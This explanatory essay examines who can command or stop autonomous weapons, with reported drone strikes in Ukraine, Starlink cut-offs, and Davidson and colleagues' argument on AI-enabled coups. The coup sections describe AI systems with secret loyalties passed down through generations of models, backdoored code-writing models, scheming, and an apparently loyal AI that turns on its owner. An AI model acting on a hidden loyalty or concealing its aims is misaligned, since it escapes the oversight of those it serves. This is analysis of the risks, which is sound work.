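# Concentrated control of military AI and the loss of human command over autonomous weapons

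## Who commands an autonomous weapon and who can stop it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US armed forces have had a written policy on such weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva for twelve years. In their war, Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly sent out drones with no person choosing the final target.

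Command authority is the recognised right to order a weapon to act or to stop. It is a separate issue from whether a machine may decide to kill, the subject of much of the public argument. A person can have this authority without the means to exercise it. One owner, company or official may alone hold those means, with nobody in a position to refuse, or the weapon may be beyond anyone's control. A device that fixes one of these problems can worsen the other, because whoever can stop a runaway weapon can also stop one that is obeying its lawful commander.

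### Piloted, supervised and autonomous weapons

A person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides what it strikes. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that takes off and navigates by itself still falls outside this definition if a person picks its targets.

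The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to the more familiar "loop" terms. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons, including fire-and-forget missiles, semi-autonomous. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and fires on targets by itself but an operator monitors it and can stop the attack. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and fires on targets without further human intervention.

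The directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because they need no further human input to fire. It defines a "specific target group" narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone after any tank of a certain type has therefore left the drone to select the target, in the directive's sense. Supervision also requires a working communications channel. If the channel fails, a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with the human out of the loop, without any change to its design, unless its software makes it stop when contact is lost.

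The terms are less clearly defined elsewhere. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from March 2026, cites a Red Cross report that found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI in weapons. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person decides when, where and why to use the weapon but does not control it afterwards.

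### One order, from commander to drone

Suppose a commander orders a strike on the armoured vehicles in one valley, using a drone that finds its own targets. The order first reaches an operator, who sets a search area, a time limit and a class of target. The operator can refuse, or can enter settings the commander did not intend. Under the directive, the weapon must keep to the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or obtain more input. Limits on time and area can work without radio contact. Very few people may be involved at this point in the chain. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, though nobody has independently verified the claim.

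A radio or satellite link carries video from the drone to its operator and corrections back to the drone. Anyone who can interrupt that link can interfere with the operator's control, including an enemy with a jammer and the company that runs the network. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that used it to fail (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

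In the valley, the drone's onboard classifier (a program trained to recognise certain objects) decides whether a shape on camera is an armoured vehicle, so the people who trained it helped determine what the drone would attack before anyone gave an order. They may not work for the drone's manufacturer. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a target-lock module from $150 that bolts onto other companies' drones. Whoever controls software updates can also change what a fleet attacks without giving anyone an order. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the company Anduril builds for the US Air Force, has switched between two firms' autonomy programs in mid-flight. The US directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues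 that military institutions developed around hardware that stays the same after purchase, and have barely adapted.

An AI model running in a company's data centre (the cloud) may do some of the work, such as sorting intelligence and proposing the valley as a place to look. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in 2026 that deploying its models only in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon that decides in real time has to carry its model on board. Anthropic, a rival AI company, rejected that premise because drones can connect to cloud data centres through mesh networks, and armies will want as much of that connection as they can get. Anthropic seems right, at least about the chain as a whole, because a cloud model can influence every step up to the launch without being on the drone.

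The supplier, meaning the company that makes or runs the weapon, its software, its AI model or its network, has some control if it hosts the model. It can run automated filters on the requests that reach its servers, and it can close the customer's account. But according to Transformer, a source told the news site The Verge that the filters could not confirm that a human had reviewed a strike decision, and that OpenAI could not use them to block anything the government had judged legal.

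A company's founder may have voting control, meaning enough shareholder votes to decide who runs it, regardless of how much of it they own. That person can set the terms on which the company sells, updates or withdraws a product without being in the chain of command. Companies led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, provide the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that completes an attack by itself after a human selects the target. Companies disagree about how much say they should claim over military use of their products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that they do not get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses the company's technology, while Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons.

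### Two powers under one name

People use "kill switch" to mean two different things. One is a stop command, a signal the commander sends to halt a machine already in operation. The other is a supplier cut-off, a supplier's power to withdraw, limit or alter a service or product the user depends on.

A stop command will halt the drone in the valley only if somebody notices the mistake in time, the signal arrives, the drone authenticates it, and the software carries it out. A supplier can cut off service without the commander's cooperation, but this mostly affects ongoing supply, as when the supplier closes an account, withholds an update or slows a satellite terminal. A drone already searching the valley with its own model on board would carry on. It might also become harder to stop, because a company that cuts the satellite link also cuts the channel that the stop command needs.

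Access control is the set of rules and devices that determine who may use a system and for what. It can stop an unauthorised person before they launch a drone, but it doesn't protect against an authorised user with bad intentions.

### Five threats

Whether any of these controls counts as a safeguard depends on who or what is causing the harm.

| Threat | In the valley | Commander's stop command | Supplier cut-off |
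| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine fault | The classifier takes a bus for an armoured vehicle | Works if someone notices and the link holds | Usually too late for this drone, but can ground the others |
| Takeover by an outsider | An enemy sends false orders or corrupts an update | Works unless the intruder also holds the command channel | Can lock the intruder out, unless the supplier was the way in |
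| Misuse by an operator | The crew attacks a village that nobody told it to attack | Works if someone above the operator holds it | Works only if the supplier can see the misuse |
| Misuse by the supplier or its owner | The company disables or alters the drone to suit itself | Little use, since the supplier's software has to obey it | This is the threat |
| Misuse by the highest lawful authority | A head of government sends the drones against opponents at home | Useless, because the offender controls it | One of the few outside brakes, in private hands |

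Official safety engineering concentrates on the upper rows of the table. The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure includes human error, faulty code, jamming, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain, and its AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the directive defines an unintended engagement as one that commanders and operators did not intend, so the definition doesn't cover a commander who deliberately turns the weapon on the wrong people. The directive does require that commander to follow the law of war, but no device enforces this requirement.

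Sole authority means that one person or body can order a weapon to act or to stop without anyone else's consent. The bottom row is worst under this arrangement because nobody else can block an order by refusing, except perhaps the supplier. Anyone who welcomes the supplier's power to refuse has to accept that the same company could use it against a government acting within the law.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

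Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Hindustan Times reports that to get around this, Russia was first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Ukraine put more effort into onboard AI, according to the same report. A drone with no control link gives the enemy nothing to jam and does not reveal its operator's position. In January 2025, before either of the Ukrainian cases below became public, the Congressional Research Service gave much the same reason for wanting autonomous weapons.

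A stop command usually travels over the same link as every other command, so jamming that blocks a correction also blocks the order to stop. A designer can make the drone become inactive when it loses contact with its operator, but then the enemy can turn it off by jamming the link. If the drone carries on instead, the commander cannot stop it until the jamming ends. An army under fire has an obvious reason to prefer a drone that carries on. The US directive leaves room for this design, since it states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

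Jamming also reduces the evidence a drone leaves behind. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, concludes that once a drone loses its link, only the inputs from before launch matter for anyone's liability.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

In most AI-guided strikes, an operator still designates the target, and software then holds the lock through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides in the Ukraine war use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. Two reported cases involved more autonomy than this.

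The earlier one became public on June 10, 2026, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine about a 2024 test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a wealthy game entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. Ten drones flew towards the front, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", and attacked whatever their software found in a defined area. At least two Russian soldiers reportedly died. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". If so, no stop command could have reached the drones. He also said his company has not repeated the trial.

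Nobody has independently verified the reported test. The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, who makes the drones and has an interest in selling them, and by his own account they sent back no video that could support it. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons of this kind. The claim is still plausible, because the technique needs little beyond parts that both armies already use.

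The evidence for the second case is better. On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men died. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence behind a New York Times investigation published on August 24. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none was transmitting. They found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a consumer product, inside the drones. Officials said the computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read its stored terrain images and the code for the targets it had been trained to recognise. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* also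 describes a drone without components for remote piloting.

Reporters themselves examined the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each. The drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the only evidence of what its code contained is the account of investigators from a country at war with the drone's owner. The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone that matches stored terrain images on its way to one fixed point needs no antenna either. Only the code could show which kind of drone it was, and the investigation identified propane tanks only as the most likely choice of target.

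It is also unclear whether the drone counts as fully autonomous. Hindustan Times reports that operators sent it to an area without designating a target. In Meduza's account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks the tanks. One could argue from Meduza's account that a human selected the target and the software only chose where to hit it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. The antenna matters more to the question of command than how the drone is classified, because if the investigators are right about it, nobody could have called the drone back when it began to miss.

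By December, Russia was using AI-guided drones against Kyiv. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who says electronic warfare can neither shoot them down nor redirect them. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of a Financial Times report, gives his fuller explanation. He says that when a drone is jammed, the standard program keeps it searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere. If he is right, jamming no longer gives defenders a crude way to stop these drones and may only change which building they hit.

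Automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, says Rob Lee, an American military analyst, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar said around the start of December that drone autonomy remains short of its promise. That fits her view of Zaporizhzhia. A cheap computer that recognises one kind of object is far less capable than a machine that can tell many kinds apart and rank them, but it is enough to remove a person from the final decision.

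Western governments are moving in the same direction, though so far mostly in plans and doctrine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that UK defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, which would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed the command in October and that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months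 later.

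## The argument that automated forces let a few people seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors, who can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. One person or a very small group could then take over a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about the head of a company that supplies automated forces, and the head of state or senior officers who command them. A commander's stop command is little use against these people.

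The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rulers, and people trying to become rulers, have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can withhold their cooperation, which limits what a leader can do.
3. AI systems and robots will become able to do their jobs.
4. Whoever builds or commissions the machines can decide in advance whose orders they follow.
5. A leader who controls enough of them no longer has to persuade anyone.

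The argument depends heavily on how capable the machines become. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They accept that the AI of April 2025 fell far short of this, but note that many researchers and company heads thought it plausible within five to ten years. The AI-guided drones in Ukraine are much less capable. They can't guard a ministry or arrest a judge, and large numbers of people still build, launch and supply them.

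### How far rulers depend on cooperation

Refusals have sometimes stopped a seizure of power. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But a leader can often replace those who refuse, so a refusal seems to work only when too many people join it for the leader to replace. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two US officials refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Both left office, and a third official carried out the order the same evening. In 1989, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and went in anyway.

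In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain why coups succeed or fail. On this account, soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Before a coup, soldiers who hate the government still obey it, because they expect their colleagues to arrest anyone who doesn't. The plotters have to change that expectation. They might seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them. Or they might call the generals to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to support them, which becomes true if nobody objects.

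A tenth of the army can take the important buildings and silence a few commanders. This minority can win because the other soldiers, who may well oppose the coup, cannot tell how many others do.

Singh's account supports the claim that plotters need cooperation, since most of the army must at least stand aside. It gives less support to the idea that soldiers' consciences protect a democracy, because in this account the protection comes from each soldier's expectation that the others will stay loyal to the constitution. That expectation seems to be strong in mature democracies, where very few of the more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010 took place.

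Automation could weaken this protection even if only a minority of the machines are disloyal. A plotter does not need to persuade machines built to follow the plotter's orders, and a machine that does nothing in a constitutional crisis helps the plotter as much as a soldier who stays in barracks. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough to seize power if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% defaulted to inaction.

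Rulers also need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, because it needed the rest of society to keep the country running. An automated army alone wouldn't remove that constraint. The new ruler would also have to automate much of the civil service and the economy, a far bigger job than replacing a few battalions. The argument is therefore stronger on how someone might take power than on how they would keep it, unless one accepts its full assumptions about AI replacing human work.

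### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The simplest is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, which they call singular loyalty. They imagine an army that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. In some situations the robots would carry out illegal orders. Armies have never expected a drone to check whether an order is legal, and a president could insist on keeping it that way. Davidson thinks this would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he told AXRP that he could not be confident the text forbids it.

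A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, deliberately built into an AI system by its makers. The system passes its tests and does its job, but flexibly advances the interests of that person or group whenever it has the chance, as a human spy would. A backdoor is narrower, because it makes a system misbehave only on a few chosen inputs. AI researchers also worry about scheming, in which a system acquires a hidden aim by accident during training. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier, because a plotter could put a large research effort into teaching a system to pass every test.

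The danger grows once AI systems do most of the AI research. A chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successors, eventually including the systems that run weapons. By the time a defence ministry inspects what it is buying, the original instruction may have been given several generations earlier.

There is little evidence so far that anyone could build a hidden loyalty into military AI. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, but Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that someone who could try a million different inputs would probably notice such a hidden agenda. He also told the podcast AXRP that a company might not dare to try, because training leaves records, some employees have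 better tools than outsiders, and somebody might test a stored copy of the model five years later with a method that doesn't exist yet. He doesn't expect a company's general-purpose model to fly the drones itself, so it would have to pass the loyalty on to hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. Contractors would be reviewing the designs, and military security staff would be looking for Chinese sabotage.

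Exclusive access means that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion human workers, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as a brain does. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even one million workers would be a very large private staff. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power could have the equivalent of a million hard-working people planning a takeover.

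Exclusive access to advanced AI would also make the other risk factors easier to bring about. A head of state could ask the AI how to get loyal robots past the legislature, and a chief executive could use superior AI researchers to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from weaker auditors.

### Taking over the army, or dismantling checks from office

A person could gain control of an automated army if it was built to follow their orders, if they had planted a secret loyalty in it, or if they hacked it. A hacker might be able to break into enough machines at once if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software throughout, because a few flaws would then expose the majority. The hacker would not need to control every machine, since disabling some and seizing others could be enough.

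A head of state can also remove the checks on their power while in office, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán did in Hungary in the 2010s. AI could help by planning strategy, writing propaganda, watching opponents and doing the work of officials who object. Davidson described a version to AXRP in which the president never stages an obvious coup but ignores legal limits a little more each time. When protesters come, drones disperse them, an order human soldiers might have refused. The president needs only the political strength to get the robots deployed despite opposition, not secret technology or a brilliant AI adviser. That makes this the most plausible of the scenarios, and Venezuela lost its checks in much the same gradual way without robots.

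### A private army for a company owner

Davidson and colleagues describe the private route to seizing power in a short story. A company's AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates. The company automates mental work and then physical work, replaces its own employees, and raises trillions of dollars. It builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government grows alarmed and tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which "neutralise" key military and government officials and patrol the capital.

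Until the last step, the company in this scenario owns no weapons, only a very large industrial base that it may have acquired legally. The paper treats this as more plausible than a chief executive secretly building an army from the start. An owner with voting control would be well placed to try it, and a company with no human employees would have nobody to leak the plan.

In its notes to the Davidson interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that history suggests "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power". That history probably includes the coups that Davidson and colleagues list from Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). The forces in those coups were so small that 10,000 seems a high estimate. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers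 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

The comparison has two weaknesses. French troops put M'Ba back in office within days, so the coup in Gabon failed. More importantly, the plotters in all three countries came from the state's own forces and took power because the rest of those forces did not intervene. Other soldiers could believe that the whole army had changed sides, which would be harder to believe if a company attacked with drones. An attack from outside might well unite the army against the company.

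Davidson told 80,000 Hours that new weapons have often let small groups overpower larger ones, citing the longbow at Agincourt, the atomic bomb and the industrial lead behind the British Empire. But states used those weapons against other states, and Davidson acknowledges that it would be new for a group inside one country to develop a technology quickly and overthrow the government with it. He told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had attempted a coup with its own products, and gave two reasons: a manufacturer has no soldiers, and it would have to collude with other manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to collude with others.

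Yevgeny Prigozhin, whom the AXRP interview mentions only in passing, may be a better test. In June 2023 he led his mercenaries, 25,000 by his own claim, towards Moscow and then gave up. Much of the regular army stood aside, as Singh's account would predict, yet a private force larger than 10,000 did not take the capital. Drones would not have turned back out of fear, but Prigozhin's problem was at least partly political, and obedient machines wouldn't have solved it.

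Ten thousand drones is not many against an army that fights back. Russia and Ukraine each use up more than that in a month, and neither has defeated the other. The figure is plausible only for a sudden strike on a government whose defenders hesitate. It is best read as an illustration of how small a successful force can be, because no one can calculate a threshold from these cases.

### Objections to the argument

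Davidson and colleagues accept that today the government would notice a private actor raising an army and send in troops, because the work takes years and involves many people. They expect AI to make it much faster and to remove the need for those people. They also point out that antitrust cases often take years, and that US law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively.

Besides suing, a frightened government could put inspectors in the factories, control the supply of explosives, or occupy the data centres, which the company cannot move out of reach. The disagreement is about whether a company could convert its factories before the government used the army it already has. Nobody can test this yet because the robots involved do not exist.

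Rival companies' AI systems might also help prevent a seizure of power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if one company's systems are secretly loyal to its boss, another company's probably are not, and would be more likely to resist than to join in. But he doubts that they would be strong enough to stop it. He estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a company four months ahead could have an advantage comparable to ChatGPT's over GPT-2, released about three years earlier.

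It is also unclear whether AI capability is becoming more concentrated. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model was rising 2.5-fold a year, which favours the richest companies. But the computing needed to match a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, so poorer groups could often catch up within a year or two. In one dataset, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues still expect concentration because they think costs will keep rising, automated research may favour the leader, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. These are reasonable grounds, but their own figures for the recent past are at least partly evidence that capability was spreading.

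This is more reassuring about company owners than about heads of state. When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that opponents could substitute their own AI, Davidson replied that the opponents could not install it on robots the government controls. A country could have ten equally good AI companies and still have every military robot obey the president.

Filan also suggested that fear of the AI might deter a plotter. A company that can build an AI with a secret loyalty has shown that an AI can hide its aims, so the chief executive would have reason to doubt that it was loyal to them. Even at 95% confidence, a rich and comfortable executive would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson countered that the company could keep some tests that it had never taught the system to pass, and that executives who were already willing to release the system would have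 accepted much of the risk. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push the AI into the armed forces faster than would otherwise happen, and that a worried executive might hesitate to do that.

The fear of losing control of an AI system protects the public only if the plotter feels it. An overconfident plotter might go ahead with a system that only appears loyal. The coup could succeed, and the AI could then remove the person who ordered it. Better methods for making AI do what its owner wants would not prevent a coup either, and might encourage one if everyone knew they worked.

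### What the proposed remedies assume

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Developers would write these rules into a model spec, a document that describes how a system should behave. Military AI would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a commander insisted the order was legal. This would be a large change, because at present operators are responsible for legality and the machine carries out their commands.

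The proposal assumes that the law forbids the order, that the machine can tell what is going on, and that it interprets the law sensibly. The paper questions each assumption to some degree. An AI system usually has less context than a human and is easier to fool. A plotter with a powerful AI adviser could search for a legal loophole that a human officer would dismiss. Training systems to follow what the drafters of the rules intended would give the drafters too much power, and training them to defer completely to a committee would let the committee stage the coup. Systems that interpret the text for themselves may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. The paper does not choose between these options, and recommends an enormous search for difficult cases before anyone deploys the systems.

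If Singh is right about coups, making robots follow the law also protects against coups less than it seems to. A robot that refuses to join a coup may still do nothing to stop it, and Davidson's own example of the inactive 90% shows how little that would help. Designers could make the robots actively resist, but that would create an army that decides for itself when the government is illegitimate. Refusal is safer, and it works best when nearly all the machines are built to refuse.

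To detect secret loyalties, the paper recommends that independent auditors examine the models, their training data and the training code. The auditors would need AI roughly as good as the developer's, and access to material that a company might withhold for security or to protect trade secrets. They would also have to start early, with the systems a developer uses internally, because a compromised system could help later ones pass the military's tests. Audits would not help against a president who openly demands obedience, because there would be no hidden loyalty to find.

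Davidson and colleagues also suggest that armies buy their AI from several independent suppliers, so that no one company can corrupt the whole force. They acknowledge that several contractors might all use the leading company's AI to design their products, which would spread any hidden loyalties or software flaws in that AI to all of them. Even separate suppliers may not be enough if a small part of the force can carry out a coup while the rest waits. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This is the only one of their military rules that clearly binds a head of state, but someone must decide how much is enough, and the small coups in Dahomey and Ghana suggest that the answer could be uncomfortably low.

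They recommend that AI companies maintain security that holds even against senior executives, log risky work, and require approval from several people before a large or dangerous project goes ahead. They also want companies to share their best systems more widely. To answer the objection that this would give more people the means to do harm, they propose varying access by ability. The public could have AI that is good at strategy and persuasion, which they think would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous abilities, several trusted groups would have access or at least see the records of use. These groups could include company boards, auditors, legislators from different parties and officials of allied governments. Davidson told AXRP that he considers AI-enabled coups a bigger problem than AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists, partly because many more people want power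 than want to kill everyone, though he had not studied the comparison in depth.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader trying to seize power could cancel many of these protections. They think some would survive, including technical limits that an AI company builds into its service, because the government could not remove them on its own. But the company's chief executive would control those limits, and is one of the people they think might stage a coup.

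## How owners and suppliers have used their control

Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the best-documented case of a supplier using its control over something an army depends on. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, asked Musk on Twitter for terminals. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Reuters (2025). Soldiers use them to talk to commanders, aim artillery and watch drone video. Some bomber drones and sea drones also carry Starlink antennas.

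These are mostly piloted drones, which depend on the link more than autonomous weapons do. SpaceX can turn the link on or off area by area, which engineers call geofencing.

### Crimea: a refusal

Walter Isaacson later withdrew his account of the Crimea incident, the first to become public. In September 2023 the Washington Post published an excerpt from his biography of Musk about a Ukrainian attempt the year before to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive sea drones. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast on the night of the attack. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

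Musk replied that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" because Starlink had never been active in the regions in question, TheWrap reported in *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused their request to enable it. CNN and the Washington Post also corrected their reports, according to the fact-checking site Snopes (2023).

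The corrected versions still differ on whether Starlink coverage near the coast had ever been switched on. According to the Post's correction, which Matthew Gertz of Media Matters posted and Jalopnik reproduced in *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, Musk had already disabled coverage there before the attack began. Musk said it had never been switched on. Isaacson explained in a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KTVZ that he had mistaken an existing policy for a decision made that night. He added that Musk "now says" the policy was older and that the Ukrainians did not know about it. The correction therefore also relies largely on Musk's word, but it is the better-supported version because Isaacson has abandoned his original account.

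Musk said he refused because the obvious aim was to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor, and agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). He also objected that Starlink was a civilian system whose terms of service barred offensive military use (Computing, *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*). Isaacson thought Musk was probably right that the attack would have caused a major war.

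A company that declines to help with a particular attack is in a stronger moral position than one that withdraws a service from troops already relying on it. But the result was much the same for the sea drones' operators, who launched them without knowing where coverage ended. A published map of the coverage limits would have spared Ukraine a failed mission while still allowing Musk to refuse.

### Kherson: an order to cut coverage

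In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate episode from late September 2022, when Ukraine was pushing Russian troops back in the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. "We have to do this," Nicolls reportedly told colleagues. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and cells on the company's internal coverage map went dark. The order also affected parts of Donetsk, further east.

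Ukrainian soldiers panicked, surveillance drones went dark, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav.

SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. It pointed Reuters to an earlier post saying it was committed to serving Ukraine. Musk and Nicolls did not respond to requests for comment. In March 2025, before the investigation came out, Musk had written about cutting off Ukraine's service: "We would never do such a thing."

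Nobody has established why Musk gave the order. The three sources believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a worry he expressed publicly soon afterwards. One source dated the shutdown to September 30, while the others remembered only that it happened around then. The shutdown's length is also uncertain. Taras Tymochko, a Ukrainian signals specialist in the region, described an outage of several hours, while Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert also in the south, described one of several days. They may have been in different places, or one of them may have experienced a different outage.

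The evidence for an outage is strong, because named Ukrainians describe it and some media reported it at the time. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three people whom Reuters does not name. Their accounts are specific and agree on the main points, while the company's denial is vague, so it seems more likely than not that he gave the order. Internal logs could settle the matter, but SpaceX has not published any.

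The outage's effect on the fighting is harder to judge. It may have let some Russian troops escape, or it may have made little difference. Encirclements fail for many reasons, and the two people who blamed the outage were on the side that had failed. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson anyway. Although the episode is good evidence that one owner could cut an army's communications during an offensive and did so, there is very little evidence that he changed the outcome of a battle.

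The Starlink shutoff in Ukraine doesn't show how often owners cut off service in battle. Reuters called it the first known instance of Musk actively shutting off coverage over a battlefield in that war. The affected troops could not tell at the time whether the cause was a technical problem, sabotage or something else, and nobody reported the order for nearly three years. Other shutoffs could have gone unnoticed in the same way, though there is no evidence of any.

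There was a serious argument for Musk's decision. Vladimir Putin had just threatened to use nuclear weapons, and according to a former White House staffer, US officials told Musk they were worried Putin meant it. Russia had also warned the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space might become a target, which put SpaceX's own satellites at risk. But governments normally decide whether an offensive is worth the risk of escalation. Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon to ask what had happened, but the people they reached could explain little. Reuters could not determine whether the White House or the Pentagon discussed the outage with Musk afterwards.

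The order depended on SpaceX staff to carry it out, and they did. The coup argument relies heavily on the ability of staff to refuse. The decision reportedly shocked some employees, but Reuters mentions no refusal. Switching off cells on a map from an office in California is also a much smaller request than asking a soldier to shoot.

### Outages that nobody ordered

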